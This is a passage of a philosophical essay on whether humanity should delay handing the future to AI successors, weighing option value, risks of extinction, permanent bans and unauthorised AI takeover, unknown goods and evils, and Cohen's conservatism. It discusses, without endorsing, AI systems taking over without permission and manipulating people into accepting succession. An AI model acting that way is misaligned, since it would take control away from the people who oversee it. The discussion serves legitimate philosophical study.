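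McClelland's agnosticism weakens the case for waiting less than it seems to, because he thinks we can make progress on whether an AI's states would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Suppose we put the chance that successors would be conscious at 80% and can never learn more about it, and that unconscious successors would be worth 0. If conscious, the good kind would be worth 37.5 and the bad kind −12.5. Multiplying by 0.8 gives expected values of 30 and −10, as in the worked example. Finding out which kind we had would therefore raise the expected value of waiting to 22, even if we never learned whether they were conscious. Learning that too would raise it only to 23.2.

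Learning about unknown goods is harder, since nobody knows what to test for, but people can track how often they find new ones. Similarly, biologists estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once or twice. If philosophers, scientists and artists spent two centuries looking for neglected goods in human life and found almost none, any that remained would probably matter less, or at least be very hard to find.

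We might also have to build successors to learn about them. Fisher and Hanemann consider a case in which development itself produces the information. An oil company may have to drill off the coast of California to find out whether there is oil there. This strengthens the case for some development, but a few exploratory wells may be enough. Similarly, researchers might need to create some AI minds to find out how they fare, though Metzinger would object that the experiments could themselves cause suffering. Researchers would not need to replace humanity unless some good appears only when successors run a large civilisation of their own. Humans could not discover such a good while staying mainly in control, however long they waited.

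If our ignorance were permanent, the argument for waiting would fail. With *L* at 0, waiting is worth at most 14, the same as replacing now, and any loss from delay makes it worth less. If our best guess favoured humans, waiting would never change our choice, so it would mean never replacing them. Defenders of the unknown-value argument therefore have to be careful about how ignorant they say we are. Making the study of consciousness and value sound more hopeless makes it easier to believe that humans have unknown goods, but harder to believe that waiting would reveal them.

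### Whether the choice would stay open

A wait can end before anyone decides to end it if humanity goes extinct without leaving successors, if it bans successors permanently, or if AI systems take over without permission. In the worked example, extinction leaves a future worth 0, and a permanent ban leaves a human-led future worth 10. A takeover would be worth 14 if the AI systems were as likely to be good as the ones we could create today, but 6 if competition between their makers produced worse ones, with only a 40% chance of being good.

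For each outcome, the table gives the highest probability at which waiting is still at least as good as replacing now, assuming that outcome is the only danger.

| What ends the wait | Value | Limit if *L* = 0.5 | Limit if *L* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 22% | 5% |
| Takeover by worse successors | 6 | 33% | 9% |
| Permanent ban | 10 | 50% | 17% |
| Takeover by similar successors | 14 | No limit | No limit |

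The last row may be surprising. Fear of a takeover by AI systems like today's candidates is no reason to hand over to them now, since the worst that could happen is the thing we would have chosen. (This counts only the value of the resulting future. A violent takeover would also harm the people alive at the time.)

The relevant extinction risk is the extra risk from keeping humans in charge. Successors might die out too, but they might be better at surviving plagues or war. If the extra risk is 0.1% a year, it would add up to 5% after about 50 years and 22% after about 250. A long wait therefore makes sense only if the chance of learning the answer keeps rising as well.

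The danger of a permanent ban has received more attention recently. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that a short moratorium on AI could harden into a "de facto permaban". He compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but always balks at the cold water. Whenever the launch date arrives, the risk is immediate and the benefits are distant, so people put it off again. Launch could be put off forever even if everyone were consistent over time, because the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. By the time those decades had passed, a new group with the same reasons would have replaced them.

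Bostrom thinks the danger depends on who imposes the pause. If a leading company pauses by itself, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A strictly enforced worldwide ban could last indefinitely, because AI development could not continue elsewhere. But an unplanned takeover is more likely without an enforced limit, so measures against one way of losing the choice can increase the risk of another. In the worked example, some extra risk of a permanent ban would be worth accepting to avoid extinction or a takeover by worse successors, because the human-led future under a ban is better than either.

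### What delay costs

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that for every year we delay developing the technology to settle space, an enormous number of possible people never live. But he concluded that a utilitarian should still accept very long delays if they make a catastrophe less likely. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of a thousand years loses one millionth of it. Cutting the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point would make up for a delay of ten million years.

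On this reasoning, the time spent waiting matters very little to anyone who adds up value over the whole future. They care about whether waiting improves the decision and whether the choice will still be available afterwards. The reasoning does not directly favour humans. Barnett answers that AI successors could use the billion years, so replacing humanity need not waste them.

A ten-year delay matters far more to people alive now. In the 2025 exchange, Barnett assumed that about 68 million people would die each year during the decade, so a ten-year pause in AI would lead to 680 million deaths, around 8.3% of the world's population. Barnett also supposed that the pause would halve a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, which would lower each person's chance of dying by one percentage point. By these figures, even a two-year pause would lead to more deaths than it prevents.

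The estimate makes several strong assumptions. It assumes that the pause delays cures by the full ten years, with no comparable progress from other research. It also assumes that the cures prevent nearly all deaths, including those from accidents and violence, and reach nearly everyone as soon as they exist. The result also depends heavily on how much the pause reduces risk. The person Barnett was arguing with expected it to cut risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. At that rate, a ten-year pause would prevent more deaths than it caused, even if every death in the decade were preventable.

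It is also an estimate of what we would lose by pausing AI. Replacing humanity is different, because cures don't help people whom successors have killed. Medical progress is a reason to build powerful AI that works for humans. It supports immediate succession only if the successors would let existing people live out the much longer lives that cures would give them. For someone who wants to delay only succession, the 680 million deaths count against the delay to the extent that AI able to produce the cures could also take over.

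Bostrom's 2026 paper develops the same concern for existing people in much more detail. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, if all goes well, they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives a longer expected life than never launching whenever

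(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That figure compares launching now with never launching, and the answer changes considerably when people can wait for the technology to become safer. Bostrom's basic timing model assumes that safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. With an initial risk of 20%, launching at once is best under his formula if the work cuts the risk by only 1% a year. If it halves the risk every year, the best delay is about two and a half years. If it removes 90% of the risk every year, the best delay falls to about 15 months, because the work is soon done. As in the worked example, people who expect to gain nothing from a delay should not delay. Overall, Bostrom advises moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing briefly before using it fully, since researchers can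 learn most by studying the actual system.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations and the possibility that digital minds matter morally, so it does not compare humans with successors. On the forum LessWrong, a critic expected people to cite the paper's calculation in support of acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that concern for existing people is only one part of a plausible view, and that its implications are worth working out. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's models suggest that older people should generally want an earlier launch, but Haggstrom, who is 58, is more worried that AI will kill him before he is 65.

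### Bringing humanity back

Replacement would be less of a gamble if successors could reverse it. They could keep human DNA, frozen embryos and every book and recording, and later use them to raise new people. Suppose that there is a probability *R* that bad successors would recognise the mistake and restore a human-led future worth 10. Leaving aside the harm done in the meantime, replacing now is worth

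0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (10*R* − 10(1 − *R*)) = 14 + 8*R*.

This has the same form as 14 + 8*L*, the value of waiting. So with no other disadvantages, waiting would be better only if humans were more likely to discover a mistake before succession than successors were to discover and correct it afterwards.

*R* is probably small. Successors would find it hard to notice a missing good, and even if they did, they would have to give up power to beings who no longer existed to ask for it. Successors who were suffering would at least know they had a problem, but they would probably try to relieve it themselves before they thought of bringing back humans.

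The records could also be inadequate. The chemists who made artificial milk during the siege of Paris included everything they knew to be in milk. An archive of humanity would contain what its makers thought worth keeping, and a good that nobody had recognised might depend on something they left out, such as the way parents bring up children without a written method. Restoring the species would also not restore the individuals who had died. Whether it is a special wrong to destroy beings who already exist is a separate question.

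*R* might be larger because successors might be much better at research than humans. In a year, they might settle questions about consciousness that humans have failed to settle for centuries. But if AI systems could do that, humans could ask for their help during the wait, which would raise *L* too. Being better at research gives successors an advantage only if humans could not understand the results or had no good reason to trust them.

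A living human community would be much safer than an archive, because it would preserve languages, habits and family life without anyone having to know which of them mattered. Shulman and Bostrom propose leaving humans 0.01% of all resources, which might support a very large community. Succession would then be easier to reverse, although humans could regain control only if the successors agreed to return it.

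### A later handover by wiser humans

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* allows that a wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to AI. Kulveit complains that defenders of succession often shift between two claims: that some form of succession might be desirable someday, and that the forms we are likely to get if we do nothing would be good. The second is much harder to defend. Option value helps to separate the two, because it is a reason to keep succession possible but not to accept whichever successors come first.

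Waiting can also improve the successors. Bostrom notes that safety work can make a system safer and help us learn how safe it is. In the worked example, if extra time raised the probability of good successors from 0.6 to 0.7, a later handover would be worth 18 even if we learned nothing about which kind we had built. We would gain as much from an even chance of finding out for certain. Designers may be able to make some of these improvements without a theory of consciousness, for example by avoiding training methods that would be painful if the system could feel pain.

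But the people who decide later might not be wiser. Kulveit warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. Some people have already given money to personas of OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o, become emotionally dependent on them or campaigned for their rights, and Kulveit expects AI systems to become much better at manipulation. If most people favoured succession in fifty years, they might have learned something about AI minds, or AI systems might have talked them into it, and they would find it difficult to tell which. One safeguard would be to require evidence that people could check without relying on the AI systems that would benefit from succession.

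Becoming wiser could also put unknown goods at risk. If people did it by altering their brains or bodies, they might lose the same goods that Kulveit fears succession would destroy. Each change would be small, and people might not miss what they had lost. Altering only some people at first would make a loss easier to notice, because unaltered people could still say what had changed.

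## Unknown disvalue in a human-led future

The human-disvalue limb of the symmetry objection is that a human-led future may not be the safe default that the case for waiting assumes. Human life might contain a great evil that nobody has noticed. If so, a human-led future could be worth much less than the 10 assigned to it in the worked example, or even less than nothing. Keeping humans in charge would then not only forgo the chance of something better but also prolong the evil with every century of waiting.

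### Known and unknown evils

Some of the disvalue in human life is already known. People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. People slaughter more than 200 million chickens on an average day, according to Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day*. Fish are harder to count because official statistics record them by weight, but *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola et al., 2025) cites an estimate of over 100 billion farmed fish a year.

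These deaths, and the crowded lives that often precede them, are a known part of a human-led future. People disagree about how much a chicken suffers and how much that matters, but they know what they are disagreeing about. Anyone who thinks the harm of animal farming outweighs everything good about humanity already has a reason to want drastic change, without appealing to unknown disvalue.

Nobody has identified unknown disvalue, so the closest thing to an example is a possibility that a few people have raised and almost nobody acts on. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015) gives one about the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. It may let a dominant mind in one half give orders to a subordinate mind in the other, rather than uniting the halves into a single mind as we usually assume. If so, the United States contains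 about 300 million enslaved minds, and nobody has ever tried to relieve their boredom or frustration.

### Why there is probably something we have missed

Williams thinks our society is probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. Williams calls a wrong a moral catastrophe if it is serious, affects many people, and involves many members of society. Slavery was one, and it implicated people who never owned a slave but bought what slaves produced.

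The inductive argument for this conclusion starts from history. Nearly every society we know of oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, fought needless wars, or routinely tortured prisoners. Many of those responsible seem to have sincerely thought they were behaving well. The Romans were proud of having given up human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. They could see the progress they had made but not the wrongs that remained, and we are in the same position. Williams adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas Williams's own parents grew up when racial segregation was taken for granted.

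Societies have disagreed so deeply about slavery, conquest and torture that most of them must have been wrong, whichever standard is correct. This conclusion doesn't depend on judging the Romans by modern standards, which could be mistaken.

That reply assumes there is a correct standard, and Williams is writing for moral realists. Barnett is not a moral realist but could still use a weaker version of the argument. People who reject moral realism can be wrong about facts, such as whether fish feel pain, and can hold values they would abandon if they knew more.

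Williams's disjunctive argument does not depend on history. A society can be wrong about who counts morally, what harms them, what it owes the poor, whom to punish, or how to provide for future generations. Often it can be wrong in opposite directions, for example by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. Suppose we list 15 possible catastrophes and are 95% confident, in each case, that we are not committing it. If the 15 are independent, the probability that we are committing none of them is

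0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46,

so there is about a 54% chance that at least one is real. Williams considers this conservative, since a full list would be longer and many of the possibilities exclude one another. If all 15 excluded one another, the chance that one was real would be 15 × 5% = 75%. However, the possibilities might also tend to be true together. Several of them might depend on whether simple minds matter, for instance, and if all 15 depended on a single question, the chance would be only 5%.

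I find it hard to resist the conclusion that something is badly wrong. But the argument only addresses how likely a catastrophe is, and the human-disvalue limb also depends on how bad it would be. Every society on Williams's list committed terrible wrongs, yet few people infer that it would have been better if none of their members had lived. Replacing humanity would also fail to remedy some of the possible wrongs. If we are failing in a duty to help the very poor, they are worse off for it, but they would lose far more if humanity disappeared.

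### Misjudging our own lives

People could also be wrong about how well their own lives are going. The philosopher David Benatar argues in *No life is good* (2011) that they are, and that even the best human lives are bad. He cites psychological research showing that people remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, expect the future to go better than it does, and mostly rate their lives as above average. They also judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they tend to overlook bad features that everyone shares, such as spending much of the day tired, hungry or uncomfortable.

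Benatar recognises that this does not prove life is bad, because people might exaggerate the quality of lives that are still good. He therefore adds that the worst pains last longer than the best pleasures, and that an injury can take a moment while learning or recovery takes years. He asks whether anyone would accept an hour of the worst possible pain in return for an hour of the greatest possible pleasure.

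One reader, who lived with chronic pain, answered that some pleasures make the pain worthwhile, and asked whether Benatar had ever been in love. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* includes several similar replies from philosophers. David DeGrazia argues that the gladness of so many people is some evidence that their lives are good. Elizabeth Harman thinks that goods such as loving relationships outweigh being tired or hungry.

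The effect of comparison also works in both directions. If people overlook bad things that everyone shares, they should overlook shared good things too, such as breathing easily or having only one life to give to someone else. Only the bias towards happy memories and hopes gives a reason to think we overrate our lives on the whole. That bias is a reason to lower the estimate of human well-being, perhaps by a lot, but it does not show that the total is negative.

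Even Benatar, who concludes that we should stop creating new lives, does not think this permits killing people. He thinks people should decide for themselves, where possible, whether their lives have become unbearable. His argument against creating new lives also applies to conscious successors, because it covers every being that can be harmed, but it might not apply to a civilisation of machines without any experience. For Benatar, the empty future that critics of succession fear most would be one of the least objectionable outcomes.

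### Arguments that seem to favour extinction

Benatar has a separate, misanthropic argument that concerns what humans do to others. In the form given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it runs:

1. If a species inflicts suffering and death on a huge scale, and seems likely to continue, we have a presumptive duty not to create more of its members.
2. Humans are a species of this kind.
3. So we have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

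A presumptive duty holds unless something outweighs it. Benatar doubts that the good most people do can outweigh the harm, since he estimates that an average meat eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. The duty in his first premise isn't limited to a particular species, so it would also be a duty not to create successors if they were likely to be as destructive as we are.

Mogensen discussed several such arguments in an interview recorded in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good with their careers. The most common one concerns farmed animals, whose lives may contain so much suffering that they would be better off never having been born. Another concerns wild animals, whose numbers humans reduce by taking over their habitats. This reduction is bad only if wild animals' lives are generally worth living, and Mogensen thinks we should be very uncertain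 whether they are.

A third argument, from Mogensen's *The Weight of Suffering* (2024), would apply even to a world without farming. It leads to the view that some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness for others could make up for it. The argument is roughly that however many wonderful lives there are, enough lives only slightly worse than nothing, say with a faint buzzing noise as their one unpleasant feature, would outweigh them. But a smaller number of lives spent in constant agony is worse than any number of lives with a faint buzz. So those lives of agony outweigh the wonderful ones, however many wonderful ones there are. If even a few such lives are bound to occur in the long run, it seems better for all sentient life to end. In a passage quoted in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering*, Mogensen calls this implication the view's greatest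 drawback.

We could avoid this conclusion by setting the threshold at a depth of suffering that no life will ever reach, or by denying that enough slightly bad lives always outweigh good ones. On the second view, the best human lives might justify any number of farmed shrimp whose lives are barely worse than nothing. Mogensen warns us to be suspicious of this reply because it is so convenient for us.

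Asked whether we should still try to prevent extinction, Mogensen suspected that extinction would be very bad, though the arguments should make us less certain. Current trends may not continue, since humanity banned slavery almost everywhere fairly suddenly and could do something similar for animals. At most, these arguments might support a voluntary end to humanity, because an asteroid would also kill vast numbers of wild animals, and AI systems that wiped us out might destroy the rest of the living world.

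The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, and that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending it. If he is right, the part of the objection that concerns disvalue in a human-led future could become stronger over time. However, he is writing about ending the species, not about handing the world to a successor.

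### Whether successors would end the evils

An evil counts in favour of replacement only if it would stop or shrink when successors took over, as Hansson's test of alternative causes implies. Whether it would stop or shrink depends on where it comes from.

| Possible evil | Could successors repeat it? | Could humans end it and survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Farming animals for food | Probably not, since they would not need to eat | Yes |
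| Ignoring some kind of being that can suffer | Yes | Yes, once they notice it |
| Lives that are worse than those living them believe | Yes, if they misjudge themselves as we do | Partly, for example through medicine |
| An unnoticed second mind in every human brain | Yes, if one system can contain several minds | Perhaps not |

Mogensen expects the intensive farming of animals to disappear if AI systems replaced us, because they would probably have no desire for meat. But he thinks systems with values very unlike ours might be indifferent to wild animals. Intensive farming could therefore end without the AI systems having the concern for animals that would prevent other harms to them.

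Today's AI systems seem to have learned some of our indifference to animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues gave 17 language models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur most often (49%) and for meat least often (28%), which broadly matches Western opinion. More capable models were not consistently more critical.

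The test measures a blind spot only if wearing a pigskin jacket is in fact wrong. The models also differed from most people in imagined rescues, where they tended to save an animal over a human if the animal was described as more mentally capable. Successors with that tendency might correct our favouritism towards our own species but introduce favouritism towards more mentally capable beings, leaving humans among those worse off.

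*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models by having them book holiday activities for customers who never mentioned animals. Choosing at random would have avoided harmful activities 65% of the time. The best model avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine did significantly worse. The low scores partly reflect the design, since the harmful activity was always the closest match to the customer's request. However, the models avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time and a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Across the 13 scenarios, they were more likely to avoid an activity if its effects on animals had already attracted public criticism (a rank correlation of 0.58). This is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, models are least likely to avoid harms that people have not yet noticed.

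Every model avoided harm more often, by 17 to 77 percentage points, when its instructions presented the travel agency as an ethical company that cared about people, animals and places. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a game where models drive tractors and can use a little extra fuel to steer around animals. Five of six reasoning models killed under 6% of the animals they met when the instructions said their morality would count, but all six killed more than 84% without that line. Perhaps they saw no reason to spare animals in a game, although the instructions told them to treat it as real. The moral instruction's effect was also fragile, since adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised one model's kill rate from 3% to 18%.

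These results suggest that the models have the relevant moral concepts but often fail to use them unprompted. Nobody can write a prompt about an evil that nobody has identified, and the same limit applies to fixes made during training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) studies whether extra training data can make models more compassionate towards animals. This is a sensible response to a known evil, but whoever designs the data has to know which beings to include.

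AI successors might differ greatly from present models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models drift away from typical human moral attitudes as they become more capable. Such drift could help successors avoid our moral blind spots, but it could also weaken the concerns that have helped us find some of those blind spots.

Scale matters as much as inheritance. Let *i* be the share of humanity's hidden evils that successors would carry on, and *s* the size of their civilisation compared with a human-led one. Let *f* be the share that humans would eventually repair if they stayed in charge. Leaving aside any new suffering among successors themselves, replacement reduces the total only if

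*i* × *s* < 1 − *f*.

If successors kept a fifth of our evils but built a civilisation ten times the size, they would double the total. If humans would repair half of the evils, successors on that scale would have to keep less than 5% of them to produce less evil than humans would. A larger civilisation could add to the total by spreading life. *Alignment midtraining for animals* suggests that animal suffering could dominate the morality of the far future if animals are carried to other worlds and digital minds cannot suffer.

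### Whether humans find and repair their mistakes

Everything here depends on *f*, and history gives conflicting evidence about it. After accepting slavery for thousands of years, people abolished it almost everywhere within a few generations. Factory farming is a counterexample, because ending it has been harder than recognizing it as an evil. Mogensen thinks that if people in the early twentieth century had foreseen what it would become, they would probably have rejected it, but cheap meat is now hard to give up. In the 1970s, Peter Singer published well-known arguments against the treatment of animals, yet the number slaughtered is still rising.

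The record is also biased in our favor. It contains only the evils that somebody discovered, so we can't use it to estimate how many others escaped notice. And since each generation judges history by its own values, random drift in values would look like progress to the people living at the end of it. Still, some changes, such as the abolition of slavery, are hard to explain as drift. Abolitionists could point to facts about enslaved people that slave owners had reasons to ignore, and formerly enslaved people could confirm those facts.

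That kind of correction works best when victims can speak. It has worked less well for animals, and it would not work at all for a mind that could not control what it said. I therefore expect humans to find their remaining evils more slowly than they found the earlier ones, unless science gives them new ways to tell who is suffering.

To help society discover and correct its moral mistakes sooner, Williams proposes investing heavily in science and moral philosophy, making it easier for good ideas to spread, and keeping enough money and flexibility to change course. Williams also proposes that laws expire unless people renew them, and cites the Corwin Amendment as a warning. The US Congress passed it in 1861 to avoid a war by preventing the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. The states did not ratify the amendment, but it would have entrenched a moral catastrophe.

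Williams also considers letting humanity go extinct to avoid doing any more wrong. The objection is that we would never fulfil our duties to make the world better, and would learn nothing that could improve our conduct. This objection works well against extinction but is weaker against succession, since successors could go on doing good and making moral discoveries. To show that humans should keep doing this work themselves, one has to argue that successors would be worse at it or that handing it over is too hard to reverse.

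### The same argument for unseen goods

If past societies overlooked great evils, they probably overlooked great goods too, because many of the discoveries revealed both. People who came to see that slavery was monstrous also had to recognise the worth of the lives, friendships and ambitions it had crushed. Evidence that an animal can suffer is often evidence that it can also feel pleasure.

The disjunctive argument carries over even more directly. If we list 15 independent ways human life might be better than we realise, and give each a 5% chance, there is again a 54% chance that at least one is real. The same reasoning therefore supports Kulveit's premise that humanity may bear unknown goods as well as it supports Williams's claim about unknown wrongs. But we can't tell from either list whether the unknown goods or the unknown wrongs are greater in total.

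One difference between goods and harms strengthens the case for unknown disvalue in a human-led future. People benefit from overlooking an evil that serves their interests, as slave owners did and meat eaters may, whereas they usually gain from noticing something good in their own lives. We should therefore expect to have discovered a larger share of our goods than of the harms we do to others. Goods can still escape notice if they have never been absent, and losing one rarely leads to a protest movement. I think the difference is real but modest, and it affects how much remains undiscovered, not whether human life is good overall.

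### Reform, doubt or replacement

The possibility of unknown disvalue in a human-led future succeeds as an argument for reform. If there is a good chance that we are doing something terrible, we should devote substantial resources to finding out what it is and avoid laws and institutions that would make it permanent, neither of which requires fewer humans.

This part of the objection also gives some reason to doubt human rule. People are poor judges of practices they benefit from, and the victims of those practices often have no say. That could justify giving independent bodies, or AI systems trained for the purpose, the job of looking for overlooked victims. A stronger version of the argument would support giving wise AIs authority over such questions while humans went on living their lives, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes. The travel and tractor experiments suggest that present models would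 be unreliable in that role unless someone had already told them what to look for.

An evil could justify replacing humans with AI successors only if it cannot end while humans survive, it outweighs the good in human lives, and successors would not repeat it. Animal farming fails the first condition because humans could stop it and survive. If every human brain contained a second mind that suffered, that evil might meet the first condition, but people could end it by no longer having children, without creating successors. Any reason to create successors as well would have to come from the goods they might bring.

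## Destroying what exists and not creating what might

So far, losing an unknown good along with humanity has counted as the same kind of loss as successors never having an equal good. Many people would reject this. A museum that burns a painting seems to do something worse than a museum that never commissions an equally fine one. If the same is true of civilisations, Barnett could be right that our ignorance is symmetric and still be wrong about what follows, because humans exist and successors do not yet.

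### Cohen's conservatism

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. This conservatism is not political, and most of Cohen's other work argues for equality. He objects to treating things as if they mattered only for the amount of value they hold.

*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) gives an example that shows what is wrong with that habit. Suppose Michelangelo carved his David from a unique material, and later found that he could destroy it and use the material for an even more beautiful Eve. If only the amount of beauty mattered, he should do it. Cohen would say that this fails to value the David as the particular valuable thing it is. He calls this particular value, and distinguishes it from personal value, which a thing has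 because of its relation to someone. For example, a woman may keep her wedding dress even if she could exchange it for a finer one, because she was married in it.

Cohen thought both kinds of value give us reasons to preserve human beings, because humans have a certain kind of value and because "they are us". He would not even want to remove all our faults, such as envy, because he saw them as part of what makes us the creatures we cherish. Someone who agrees with him will not be persuaded by a list of ways successors would be better.

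The bias can be outweighed, though Cohen thought we should still regret what we lose. Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, says we should replace *x* with *y* only if *y* is better than *x* by more than the extra weight *x* has because it exists. If a human-led future is worth 10 and this extra weight is 3, successors would have to be worth more than 13.

Critics doubt that we are reluctant to destroy valuable things simply because they already exist. Pugh and colleagues change the example so that Michelangelo has just finished the Eve and immediately thinks of a better statue he could make from the same material. Destroying the Eve now seems much easier to accept, which suggests that our reluctance to destroy the David comes largely from its long history. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues similarly that people who care only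 about outcomes can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. Humanity's history would then be one more known good in favor of preserving humanity. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals instead to the pain of losing things we have become attached to. That reason would be weaker if humanity gradually died out over several generations and the last people had grown up more attached to AIs than to other humans.

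Bader's more basic objection is that once *y* has replaced *x*, *y* gains extra weight because it now exists. We should therefore dread the replacement beforehand but may have to welcome it afterwards. Bader also asks whether existing bad things call for a matching bias towards destroying them. If they do, Cohen's principle helps both Kulveit and the human-disvalue limb. Such a bias could even lead us to keep replacing something bad with something slightly worse, because the existing evil would always count for more than the new one.

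Bader thinks it would be better to say that existing things have a status we must respect than to add a bonus to their value. This is more natural when the existing things are people. We object to killing a person because it wrongs that person, without calculating how much extra value they had because they already existed.

Another limit is that Cohen's principle favours humans over their successors only while we can still avoid succession. According to Bader, Cohen's "existing" things include future things that will exist whatever we do. If Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, and if we already know which successors are coming, the principle protects them as much as us.

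### The reversal test

Someone might suspect that Cohen has only made a principle out of our preference for whatever we are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a case of this preference among electricity customers in California. Researchers offered six combinations of reliability and price to two groups, one of which had a much more reliable supply than the other. In the group with reliable power, 60.2% chose the service they already had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable power, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

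Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for the way things are. Under their test, people who think it would be bad to change something in either direction should explain why its present level is the best one. Their main example is human intelligence. People who oppose raising it rarely want to lower it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped at exactly the right point.

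Applied to AI succession, the test might go like this:

1. Choose something that can vary, such as how much the minds that shape the future differ from ours.
2. Successors would be a large change in one direction, which opponents think would be bad.
3. A change in the other direction would put the future in the hands of minds more like those of our distant ancestors. Most opponents would think that was bad too.
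4. They should therefore explain why, of all possible minds, present human minds are the best ones to shape the future.

Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. This is another form of the forgone-goods limb. Bostrom and Ord conclude, much as Barnett does, that uncertainty about the results of a change is no reason to resist it unless we should expect the bad surprises to outweigh the good ones.

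The reversal test is less powerful against opponents of succession than against opponents of making children cleverer. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a note that it is less conclusive about very large changes, since a wide range of possibilities is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak in value. Few changes would be larger than replacing humanity. The result also depends on what we vary. If we vary the power of AI systems, anyone who wants them to have less power than they have today passes immediately. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think.

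Bostrom and Ord also have a double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, and we use gene therapy to offset the effect. Years later the poison disappears, so people will become cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would put the poison back. Bostrom and Ord argue that we should therefore have been willing to use the therapy even without the poison.

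In the succession version, a disease makes most people infertile, and we create conscious AIs to keep civilisation going. When the disease disappears, we would not destroy the AIs to restore the original population, nor would we stop people having children. This seems to show that we should create such AIs now. But a follower of Cohen can reply that we would keep the AIs because they would already exist, which is no reason to create them. Even if the argument works, it supports a world with both humans and AIs and gives no reason to remove the humans.

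### Nebel's defence

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) argues that it is sometimes rational to prefer the status quo because it is the status quo. In the Bible, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Even if the new children were just as good, Job had reason to prefer that the first ones had lived, and nobody would call that preference a cognitive error.

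Cohen's principle therefore provides an answer to the reversal test. An opponent of succession can argue that a change in either direction would destroy something valuable that already exists, without claiming that human minds are the best possible. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of a change may still outweigh the loss. Nebel also explains what follows from Cohen's principle but doesn't offer a new argument for it.

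The principle does not protect everything we are used to. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, with no accidents, expense or confusion. Driving on the left is not valuable in itself, so the fact that Britain already does it seems no reason to refuse. The principle also gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm, and Nebel thinks these usually matter more than the valuable things that come with them, such as pyramids built by slaves. A great hidden evil in human life could therefore outweigh the case for preserving human life.

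Nebel's defence also does not show that humans are better than successors. Someone who follows Cohen may reasonably prefer whichever of *x* and *y* already exists. If successors had already replaced us, the same principle would be a reason to keep them rather than bring us back. And if people create AIs during a long wait and those AIs are moral patients, they will be existing bearers of value too.

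### Those who never exist

Many people think that not having a child wrongs nobody, however happy the child would have been. The reason seems to be that nobody exists to have a complaint, whereas a person who is killed does have one. On this view, destroying humanity would wrong eight billion people, but refusing to create successors, even forever, would wrong no one. The forgone-goods limb would then lose most of its force.

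But most people who hold this view also think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the procreation asymmetry, because it treats a miserable life as a reason not to create someone but doesn't treat a happy life as a reason to create them. Both judgments are hard to justify at once. If a happy child loses nothing by never existing, because there is nobody to suffer the loss, then a miserable child gains nothing by never existing either. The reasoning that excuses us from creating happy people therefore seems to leave no objection to creating miserable ones.

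The usual reply is that the miserable child, once born, exists and can complain. But the happy child would also exist and could be glad, so a defender of the asymmetry has to explain why the complaint counts and the gladness does not. In an online debate about succession, one defender argued that people can wish they had never been born but cannot wish for something they know they already have, so existence can go against someone's wishes but never fulfil them. This relies on an odd idea of preference, since someone drinking tea can still prefer it to the coffee they turned down.

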